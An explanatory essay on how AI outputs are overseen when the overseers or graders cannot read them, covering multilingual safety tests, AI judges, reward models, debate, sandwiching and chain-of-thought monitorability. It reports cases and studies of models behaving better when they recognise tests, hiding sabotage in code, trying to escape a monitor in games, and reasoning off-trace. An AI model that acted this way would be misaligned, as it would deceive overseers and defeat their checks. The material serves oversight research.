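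That was in early 2024. The strongest models have improved greatly since then, but weaker ones still have the problem. Azime and colleagues call it "incidental non-assistance", meaning that a model fails to help with a harmful request because its reply is broken, incomplete or irrelevant. The AI judge gave OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS 20B 6.4 out of 100 for the linguistic quality of its answers in African languages, against 53.7 in English. Anyone who counted only how often such a model provided harmful help would overestimate its safety.

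A model that is harmless in Wolof only because it cannot read the language may start to help with dangerous requests once its developer improves its Wolof, unless it also learns when to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had a better record outside English because it failed to understand the prompts. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, mark answers that showed a failure to understand, such as requests for a translation or unrelated replies. It marked 4% of the answers in Javanese, 2% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali. With these removed, Grok's unsafe rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese and 12.5% in Bengali.

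The audit could have missed some failures to understand. Its instructions counted any refusal as genuine, so a model that refused because it recognised one alarming word in a sentence it otherwise could not read would have been counted as understanding it. But incomprehension could explain the whole gap between the Javanese and English rates only if about 31% of all Grok's Javanese answers were failures to understand and the audit missed roughly seven of every eight. For Bengali the share would have to be about 45%. Grok was therefore probably more cautious in these languages. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English beside short refusals in the other language.

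They audited only Grok, since they saw no signs of the problem in the other model families. The result therefore doesn't show how often other models are safe only because they are confused.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that free-form tests in poorly supported languages often fail to distinguish safety from basic grammatical failure. The study instead gave models a fixed choice of answers and measured which one the model assigned a higher probability. This avoids broken replies, but a model that doesn't understand the question or the options can still choose the safe answer by luck.

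### Who grades the answers?

One person who knew ten languages would need more than two and a half years of full-time work to read 1.9 million answers at ten seconds each. Studies of this size depend on AI judges, so it matters whether the judge can read each language.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2026) reviewed how language technology researchers use AI judges. Of 650 papers in the field's main archive that mentioned AI judges, the reviewers found only 33 that used one to evaluate text in multilingual or under-resourced settings. They report that researchers in these 33 papers tend to trust the judge too much and that results can vary by language. Most of the papers used a single judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges into a final label. Combining verdicts helps only if the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

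Many of the 33 papers compared the judge with human labels, but often in only some of the languages. Researchers use an AI judge for Hausa because they can't find enough Hausa speakers to grade the answers, and the same shortage keeps them from checking the judge. Facebook was in this position when it relied on a survey of its own contractors to learn whether they understood every Arabic dialect.

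*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared AI judges' scores with native speakers' scores for the same texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. For grammar, the correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For whether the text was proper Bashkir, it was 0.16, which could easily be chance. The judges' average scores for the different models ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, while native speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. When scoring whether the text was proper Bashkir, the judges even ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer one that native speakers preferred.

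These errors may matter more because they seem to lean in one direction. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that AI evaluators tend to give higher scores in lower-resource languages, so a developer who compared average scores across languages could conclude that a model was doing best in the languages the judge handled worst.

An AI judge's own safety rules may also block the material it is supposed to grade. This happened with some of the candidates Azime and colleagues tried out for their study. At least this failure is visible, as it was when the reviewer in Manila said they didn't know the language.

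The evidence that AI judges are reliable is stronger for safety grading than for grading Bashkir prose. Telling a refusal from a set of instructions is much easier than judging style. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 agreed with one human evaluator on 93% of a sample of the answers and with another on 97%.

### Where the 50% figure comes from

An AI judge that misreads answers makes a test unreliable, but a grader used in training can do more damage because it shapes the model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. To measure a reward model's accuracy, researchers give it pairs of answers to the same question and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

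*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) states that reward models are only 49–50% accurate in low-resource languages, "regardless of model scale". If that were true today, the usual way of training models to be safe could not work in those languages.

In a January 2024 paper, Shen and colleagues built a reward model on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it on a machine-translated English set of preferred and rejected answers. It picked the preferred answer 63.3% of the time in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and 49.4% of the time in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian. A variant trained with extra examples scored 65.9% and 49.9%.

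The claim rests on one design, at one size, in five languages. Shen and colleagues did not vary model size, so their result cannot support "regardless of model scale". The reward model was also weak in English and the other large languages. If the translation software blurred the difference between the good and bad answers in Kamba, even a perfect grader could only have guessed.

In the second study, *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages. The ten best models had average accuracies between 68% and 84%. Their lowest score in any language was 57.5%, in Persian, which is still above chance. All 23 languages are fairly well supported, so these results provide little evidence about Hausa or Igbo.

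Lucas and colleagues present the figure as a general fact in their abstract and acknowledge only much later that it derives mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs replication in more languages. They also cite Shen and colleagues for GPT-5's behavior in Javanese, although GPT-5 came out more than a year after that study. The figure is best treated as a result about older models. Several current models do far better than chance at a related task, telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Hausa and Igbo, but nobody seems to have repeated the original measurement with a modern reward model and answers written by native speakers.

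The figure still illustrates what happens when a grader cannot read the answers. If a grader picks the better of two answers with probability a, then over n comparisons it pushes the chatbot in the right direction na times on average and in the wrong direction n(1 − a) times. The difference is n(2a − 1), so the useful signal per comparison is 2a − 1.

A grader that is 84% accurate gives a signal of 0.68. At 63.3% accuracy the signal is 0.27, because 1,000 comparisons push the chatbot the right way 633 times and the wrong way 367 times, a net gain of 266. A developer whose grader is 60% accurate can make up for its mistakes by collecting more comparisons. At 50% the signal is zero, so more comparisons would teach the chatbot nothing about safety.

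The formula treats all comparisons as equally important. Even when the grader can't understand the answers, the chatbot can still learn from its preferences. If the grader prefers longer answers in those cases, the chatbot will learn to write longer ones. The developer will see the scores rise during training and may mistake this for progress.

Shen and colleagues' training results fit this account. Training with the reward model cut the share of harmful answers from 77% to 66% in the large languages, but only from 80% to 78% in the small ones. Training the model directly on translated examples of good answers, without the reward model, cut the share in the small languages to 71%. The reward model was evidently part of the problem, though the chatbot's poor grasp of these languages must have limited both methods.

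### When the researchers cannot read the language either

UbuntuGuard was meant to cover an eleventh language, Tumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia. The researchers scored the translations for quality with an automatic method that uses a GPT model to find errors. The 261 Tumbuka conversations averaged 0.38% and the policies 0.00%, so the researchers dropped the language.

A score that low could mean that Google Translate had produced nonsense, or that the GPT model was poor at Tumbuka and marked acceptable sentences as errors. These problems need different remedies, and the study had no Tumbuka speaker to tell them apart.

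Volunteer native speakers checked 20 items each in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, with one volunteer per language. The researchers used these judgments to set a pass mark of 70% on the automatic score, which they also applied to the other languages. This cutoff removed three quarters of the Igbo test items, leaving 98 of 388. The remaining items probably have simpler wording, so the models may do worse on ordinary Igbo than the published scores suggest.

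A high automatic score is also hard to interpret when nobody has read the text. The Ewe translations passed easily, averaging 97% for conversations and 95% for policies, yet Ewe had the highest error rate when the policy stayed in English, at 41%. The researchers conclude that the models have very little competence in Ewe. That is likely, but an automatic checker with the same weakness might have approved bad translations.

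Zhang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they validated their judge, GPT-5.2. Native speakers read the sampled answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other six languages. Agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, averaged about 0.75 in the three languages with native readers and 0.91 in the six translated ones, including a perfect 1 in Swahili. With 30 answers per language, the difference may be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if translation removed details that might lead a native reader to disagree with the judge.

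The researchers' dataset, MultiJail, was supposed to contain human translations of the requests, but these were less careful than the researchers expected. Native speakers rated 945 of the requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable or serious faults in 106, or 11%. No native speaker rated the Javanese requests, and Javanese had the largest share of requests with a high τ. The models may have special trouble with Javanese, or more of its requests may be faulty. Automatic translation scores suggest that translation quality was not the main reason, but those scores also come from software.

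Some developers claim far wider coverage on the same kind of evidence. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) presents a small guard model trained in 13 languages and described as supporting 100. Bansal and Mishra selected 24 languages for evaluation, and their six main benchmarks in languages other than English were all machine translations. "Supports" here means that the software will return a verdict, as does "cover" in Meta's statement that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. For most of the 100 languages, nobody has shown how often CREST's verdict is right.

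More careful benchmarks tend to leave out the hardest languages. *TukaBench* (2026) tests chatbots in seven African languages but excludes the least-resourced ones because its researchers could not count on finding reliable annotators. They warn that their results may therefore understate the problem. A company that based its list of supported languages on such benchmarks would see no sign of problems in Tumbuka, because the language would not have been tested.

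## Experiments with people who must judge what they cannot check

An overseer who cannot read a language still has to decide when to believe a translation or another model's verdict. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this situation. It recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish and had them imagine that a Spanish-speaking neighbour needed official advice about COVID-19. Participants saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe.

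Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds of help:

- **Error highlights:** software coloured the suspect words in the Spanish text.
- **Explanation:** a language model assessed the translation in a few sentences.
- **Back-translation:** Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- **Question table:** a language model answered questions about the sentence twice, from the original English and from the back-translation, and colours showed whether the answers matched.

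| Help | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 18.9% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 7.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. The gain from error highlights could be due to chance, and one participant complained that the highlights did not show what the marked words meant. People corrected as many mistakes with the explanation as with back-translation, but they abandoned a correct decision nearly twice as often. Ki and colleagues call this over-reliance. One participant wrote of the explanation, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Someone who uses it that way cannot notice when the model is wrong. Back-translation and the question table gave people two pieces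 of English to compare for themselves.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the explanation, the back-translation and the question table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. A company that asked its moderators which tool they found helpful could easily pick the wrong one.

People also recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. Without help, they were right about 73% of the safe translations but only 51% of the unsafe ones. Even with the question table, they would have shared 31% of the unsafe translations. The explanation was an exception because it made people more suspicious of all translations, so they caught 68% of the unsafe ones but became slightly worse at recognising safe ones.

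### How back-translation works and fails

Back-translation appeals to people because it needs only a free tool and a language they already know. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) records a mistranslation that illustrates how the method can fail. I have shortened the sentence and invented the return translation in step 3.

1. The sender writes, "I teach my son English."
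2. Software translates this into Czech as "Učím svého syna Angličana", using the word for an Englishman instead of the word for the language.
3. Software translates the Czech back. Since "English" is a much likelier word than "Englishman" in a sentence about teaching, the result is "I teach my son English."
4. The sender compares the two English sentences, finds them identical and sends the Czech.

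The return step corrected the mistake in the sender's copy but not in the Czech reader's. It can also garble a good translation. Suppose 10 of 100 translations are wrong, and the return step hides four of those errors and adds errors to nine of the 90 good translations. The sender sees 15 suspicious results, but only six of those translations are wrong. The other four bad translations look fine, and the sender is more confident in them than before.

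In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, 52 English speakers filled in web forms, such as a request to a hotel, through software that translated their text into Czech or Estonian. They could reword the English until they were satisfied. The researchers switched several kinds of help, including back-translation, on and off at random, and native speakers rated the results. Back-translation raised people's confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but any improvement in the translations was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

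This contradicts Ki and colleagues less than it seems to. Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to repair bad translations as well as notice them, and repairing text in a language you don't know is much harder. Most of the translations were also already good, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

The Spanish experiment probably makes back-translation look better than it is. Its bad translations were human translations with errors added on purpose, most of them serious. Google Translate had not made those errors, so it was not especially likely to undo them when translating back. In ordinary use, the same software usually translates in both directions and may undo its own errors.

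In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions from Google Translate, to 65 American physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation, also from Google Translate, or a label from software that estimates translation quality.

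The researchers scored each physician by adding their confidence when they were right and subtracting it when they were wrong, so a physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100. The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation barely changed it (7.9 to 8.6).

The result was reversed for dangerous errors. Bilingual physicians had judged the Chinese version of an antibiotic prescription highly risky. Of the physicians who saw a back-translation, 94% withheld the Chinese version, against 53% of those who saw a quality label. For a sentence about draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The software rated translations too generously, giving its worst label to only two of the nine that posed at least a moderate risk. Yet physicians had more confidence in the labels than in back-translation.

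A hospital that chose between the two tools by overall score would have picked the one that let more of the dangerous errors through. Back-translation also failed on some sentences. For example, only 31% of physicians using it held back a faulty translation of a warning not to take aspirin and similar painkillers, perhaps because the back-translated English looked fine.

The 20 clinicians whom Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* described other checks, including watching patients' faces and asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words. The second check is a good one because it tests whether the patient has understood, regardless of the quality of the translation. A moderator can't ask the author of a post to explain it.

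### When the reader sees only the translation

The participants in these experiments knew what the original text said but could not read the translation. A moderator who sees a Tamil post in English can read the translation but not the original, so back-translation is useless because it produces more Tamil. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that it would not suit such readers. The moderator could still use a model's explanation, but of the kinds of help tested, explanations led to the most over-reliance.

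*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested people in the moderator's position. At a museum in Washington, 452 visitors read Spanish messages with English translations and helped a fictional visitor retrace her steps by choosing between two pictures. In one message she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. But the translation began "Write letters and signs", which pointed to the other picture, a wall of handwritten notes.

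Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes in meaning. Those who knew none rated faulty translations about as highly as correct ones, even when the English was odd. This last group had only 63 people, split across three versions of the test, so they may have noticed a little more than the study could detect. But a misleading translation clearly led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often.

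Xiao and colleagues found that these visitors often relied on the translation because they could not assess it, not because they assumed it was right. Training moderators to distrust translations would therefore do little good unless they also had someone to ask. Awkward wording at least warns some readers. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that awkward wording reduces people's trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning can mislead them more.

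Spanish is also close to a best case. It has abundant training data and shares many words with English, which may be partly why Ki and colleagues' participants did better than chance without help. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found that Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 2% of discharge sentences in Spanish and 8% in Chinese, and Chinese is also well supported. None of these experiments used a language like Amharic or Burmese. Deng and colleagues warn that users may not know how much worse the software is in such languages and may not adjust their trust in it. People may also rely on the software most in the languages it translates worst. One physician told Deng and colleagues of using Google Translate out of "sheer desperation", often for rarer languages when no interpreter was available.

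### The first sandwiching results

Experiments on scalable oversight pose a similar problem in English. The judge can read every word but lacks the knowledge or skill to tell whether the answer is right. One design, called sandwiching, has non-experts supervise a model and experts check their work afterwards. In its first trial, Bowman and colleagues gave people a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some participants answered specialist exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

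| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people voting | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than both the model alone and people without help. This was encouraging in 2022, but each group had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for performing too well without help.

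The two tasks allowed different kinds of checking. On the story questions, participants could ask the model for a quotation and search the text for it. The exam questions had no text to search, so participants looked for inconsistencies, for example by asking about each possible answer in a fresh conversation. This method catches guessing but misses errors the model makes consistently.

The gains from voting hint at how much this mattered. On the exam questions, voting added 8.8 points when people worked alone but only 2.6 when they had all consulted the model, perhaps because using the same model made their mistakes more alike. On the story questions, where people could check the model's answers against the text, voting among people who had consulted the model added 9.2 points.

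The model also made people more confident, sometimes in wrong answers. The vote reached maximum confidence on 84 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. An overseer who reviewed only the doubtful cases would have missed all of these errors.

Later work has moved to tasks without an answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who can't fully judge software direct a stronger model, and experts then assess how close the result comes to what those people wanted.

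### Debate before human and AI judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. The hope is that the judge can recognise a false claim more easily when a capable opponent points out what is wrong with it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could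 easily be due to chance.

Debate evidently moved people toward the right answer but did not make them reliable. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, 53 of whom ended up right. If all 92 had flipped coins, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These judges had no source to consult, so they could only compare the arguments and draw on what they already knew. Debate has looked better in some experiments where the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues note that, without such a text, debate has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer alone.

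Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps to explain such differences. In that study, a strong model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution.

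The researchers compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed, and scored the judges by F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, it mostly made the judges better at rejecting wrong solutions.

Two conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can then work through the program with that input. The successful judges did their own checking in at least 90% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did so in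 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% after a debate. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they treat the two conditions as a well-supported hypothesis.

A single critique gave the judge almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing, so the method takes less work. This also suggests that having something specific to check helped the judge more than the contest between debaters did.

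Debate may also help in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models trained with debate exploited flaws in their grading less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like debate in production.

### What happens as the overseen system grows stronger

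A method that works today may fail once the overseen model improves and the overseer does not. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it:

- **Mafia:** five players try to identify one secret opponent from what everyone says.
- **Debate:** a judge reads the arguments and picks an answer.
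- **Backdoor Code:** an inspector reads a program and looks for hidden sabotage.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and learns what happened only from a narrator.

Models of different strengths played one another, and the researchers rated them with Elo scores, as chess federations rate players. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

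p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Each model also had a general ability rating. Engels and colleagues fitted curves showing how much skill in each game rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. All four fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

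The estimates already assume a helpful strategy, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five will work only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

These are projections from the fitted curves, and the games are crude stand-ins for real oversight. In the games that models actually played, even the best saboteurs did not do much better than 50% against the weakest inspectors. Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the sabotage better.

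The differences between games are more informative than the exact percentages. Stronger judges did better at Debate, but stronger debaters gained almost nothing because each faced an equally strong opponent. In Backdoor Code, the inspectors could read the whole program, yet extra ability helped the saboteurs more than it helped them. Access to everything is not enough if the reader can't work out what it does.

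### Experts who can only rule answers out

Debate is meant to make one judge more capable. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead uses many experts who each know one part of the problem. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different expert's field. The overseer picks one expert at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the overseer has the correct answer. If the expert says no, the overseer can rule out one wrong answer and check whether the AI chose it.

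A correct AI answer never matches an option that an expert has rightly ruled out. A wrong one matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If q is the share of AI answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the AI's accuracy A is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. About a third of its 30 wrong answers, or ten, will match a ruled-out option, so q is 0.90. The formula gives 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70, which matches the AI's actual accuracy, although nobody has supplied any right answers.

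However, ruling out one option provides less information than naming the right one, so the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels to get an equally precise estimate. That is about four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right only 20% of the time.

On medical exam questions, the estimated accuracy from ruled-out options was 92.7%, the same as from the full answer key. On a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels, and was too imprecise to be useful. Combining a few ordinary labels with many ruled-out options generally worked better. The researchers also used these labels to guide software that designs AI workflows, which beat hand-designed workflows on three tests.

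However, Yin and colleagues used no real experts and generated the labels from existing answer keys, so the simulated experts were never wrong. Real experts would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If wrong labels lower q by one percentage point, the accuracy estimate falls by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16.

This method could be used in content moderation to measure how well a company's software identifies the dialects of posts for routing. A speaker of Moroccan Arabic may misjudge a Yemeni post but can usually tell that it isn't Moroccan. The company could therefore ask randomly chosen speakers whether a post is in their dialect and estimate the software's accuracy from their answers. With thirty dialects, an error of one percentage point in q would shift the estimate by 29 points, so the company would do better to sort the dialects into about five regional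 groups.

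## How far the moderation cases apply to AI outputs that no human can read

Facebook's moderation failures in Burmese and Amharic matter for AI oversight only if the two situations are alike in relevant ways. The argument that they are has five premises. No single study combines them this way, so the argument as a whole is an inference from the evidence on moderation and the research on AI systems.

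1. Social media companies were responsible for posts they could not read, so they relied on indirect checks.
2. Those checks often failed without warning, and the companies' figures made the failures look like safety.
3. People who could read the posts found the failures, usually from outside the company and after the posts had spread.
4. The people who oversee advanced AI systems rely, or will have to rely, on indirect checks for outputs they cannot judge.
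5. The differences between the two situations do not make the checks on AI much more trustworthy.

If all five are true, an overseer who can't read an AI system's output shouldn't treat a clean result from an indirect check as evidence of safety until someone has tried the check on material people can read and counted what it misses.

### What the moderation record supports

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, since much of it comes from the companies' own documents and admissions. Premise 2 also holds up, except that some checks did give warning. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow, and the company's worldwide averages could look excellent while small languages went almost unmoderated. But the reviewer in Manila reported when they couldn't read a post, and Facebook's employees wrote down in 2020 how little they could see in Ethiopia.

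An absence of detected misbehaviour has already looked like safety in an AI system, at least briefly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The unexpected drop to zero had given them a reason to look further, whereas Facebook had no earlier figures for Oromo that could have raised the same suspicion.

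Premise 3 is partly true by definition, because nobody could have recorded a failure that nobody understood. Reporters and investigators also looked mainly where people had died. The record therefore can't show how often indirect checks fail. But some of the posts Reuters found in Myanmar had been up for six years, so a failure can last for years without the company noticing.

### A language with no bilingual speakers

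A thought experiment about translation helps explain premise 4. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Christiano (2020) imagines that we have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, which stands for an alien language, but no text exists in both and nobody speaks both. A language model trained on all this text becomes fluent in each language. In some sense it must know what many Klingon sentences mean, but it isn't clear how to train it to explain them to us as well as it can.

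Training on people's preferences doesn't work here, because someone who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations of a Klingon text is better. Debate between two models may not help much either. If one model translates "qapla" as "great success" and the other as "minor success", the judge would have to weigh faint evidence from many passages that use the word. To interpret each passage, the debaters would first have to agree on what its other words mean.

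Christiano describes a "vague hope" of training a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases to a person, who uses the explanations to guess the next word of a real Klingon text. The helper is rewarded when the guess is right. The text supplies the correct answer, so no bilingual speaker is needed, and the person can later use the helper to judge translations. But a reader of the post pointed out a flaw. If the text is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could announce the word or give a false explanation that leads to the same guess. It would then be rewarded without teaching the person anything true about Klingon.

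The argument is meant to apply well beyond languages. A model might predict with high confidence that a business plan will make money, based on patterns in more data than any person could read. Users who ignore such advice may fall behind competitors who follow it, yet the only way to judge the model after following it is by results, which are easy to mismeasure. Hiring more knowledgeable people won't help once the advice depends on things that no person knows.

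Most AI output today is like Burmese in that somebody could read it, but overseers already need translations of some of it.

### Which language does the model reason in?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers search these reasoning traces for signs that a model intends to do something harmful, which works only if somebody can follow them. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed two scores from 0 to 4, which a language model assigns:

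- **Legibility:** whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace.
- **Coverage:** whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer.

A trace in a different language from the question gets 0 for legibility, however clear it is. In one example, an English question asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

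Reasoning traces from five 2025 models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, but the scoring model detected no foreign languages in the other four. The questions were hard and mostly in English, and only traces that led to correct answers counted. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as measuring how readable traces are by default, and say that developers need separate tests for models that try to hide their reasoning. They also advise against training models on the scores, because a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

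These high scores would probably be much lower in some other languages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, examined models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA and found that none of 1,000 traces was in Greek, even when the question was. Under the rule about language, such traces would score at or near 0 for legibility. This is an inference, because the two studies used different models and the first did not test Greek. But an overseer who knew only the published scores would not have guessed that a Greek speaker without English could read none of the reasoning.

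The obvious remedy is to make the model reason in the user's language, though this can make it less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with eight openly available models on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Models asked to think in the language of the question often still reasoned in English, but they usually used the question's language when the researchers wrote the first words of the reasoning trace in it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

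| Language | Qwen3-14B, asked | Qwen3-14B, trace started for it | R1-Llama-70B, asked | R1-Llama-70B, trace started for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 71 | 84 | 86 |
| Bengali | 69 | 52 | 51 | 62 |
| Swahili | 48 | 24 | 63 | 62 |
| Yoruba | 42 | 20 | 40 | 36 |

The smaller model lost about half its accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba, where it did no better than random guessing among four options. The method may have caused some of this loss, since the model also lost six points in English, where its language did not change. The larger model lost almost nothing in Swahili and improved in Bengali. Across all eight models, accuracy fell on average by about nine points in Swahili and ten in Yoruba, compared with two in English.

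Further training may avoid much of this loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their models on about 59,000 examples of reasoning in Greek and a similar number of ordinary question-and-answer examples, mostly in Greek. The versions they released reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. On a set of 1,000 Greek questions, the best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5, against 77.2 for the original model. But changing only the random seed moved the score by as much as 7.7 points, so the training could have lowered the score by several points without anyone being able to tell. The researchers also work for the company that releases the models. Greek is better supported than Yoruba, so the results may not carry over to Yoruba.

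When users told the trained models to think in English, the models did so less than half the time. A Greek user might not mind, but an English-speaking safety team would now need a translation of the trace. The legibility score is based on the assumption that the user is the first person to check the trace. When the user and the safety team speak different languages, one of them will need a translation whichever language the model uses.

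A readable trace also doesn't guarantee that the model reached its answer that way. Researchers test this by cutting a trace short or inserting an error. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the trace. Zhao and colleagues report that models relied on their traces more in other languages than in English, and that larger models relied on them less. This could be because models have to work out more of their answers in languages they handle less well. Even so, English traces, which most overseers can read, may reveal the least about how the model got its answer, though the researchers don't draw this conclusion.

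### Turning internal activity into text

Models can also do part of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

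Overseers may therefore have to inspect a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Nobody can read these directly, and no bilingual speaker exists to translate them, so they are the closest practical equivalent to Christiano's Klingon.

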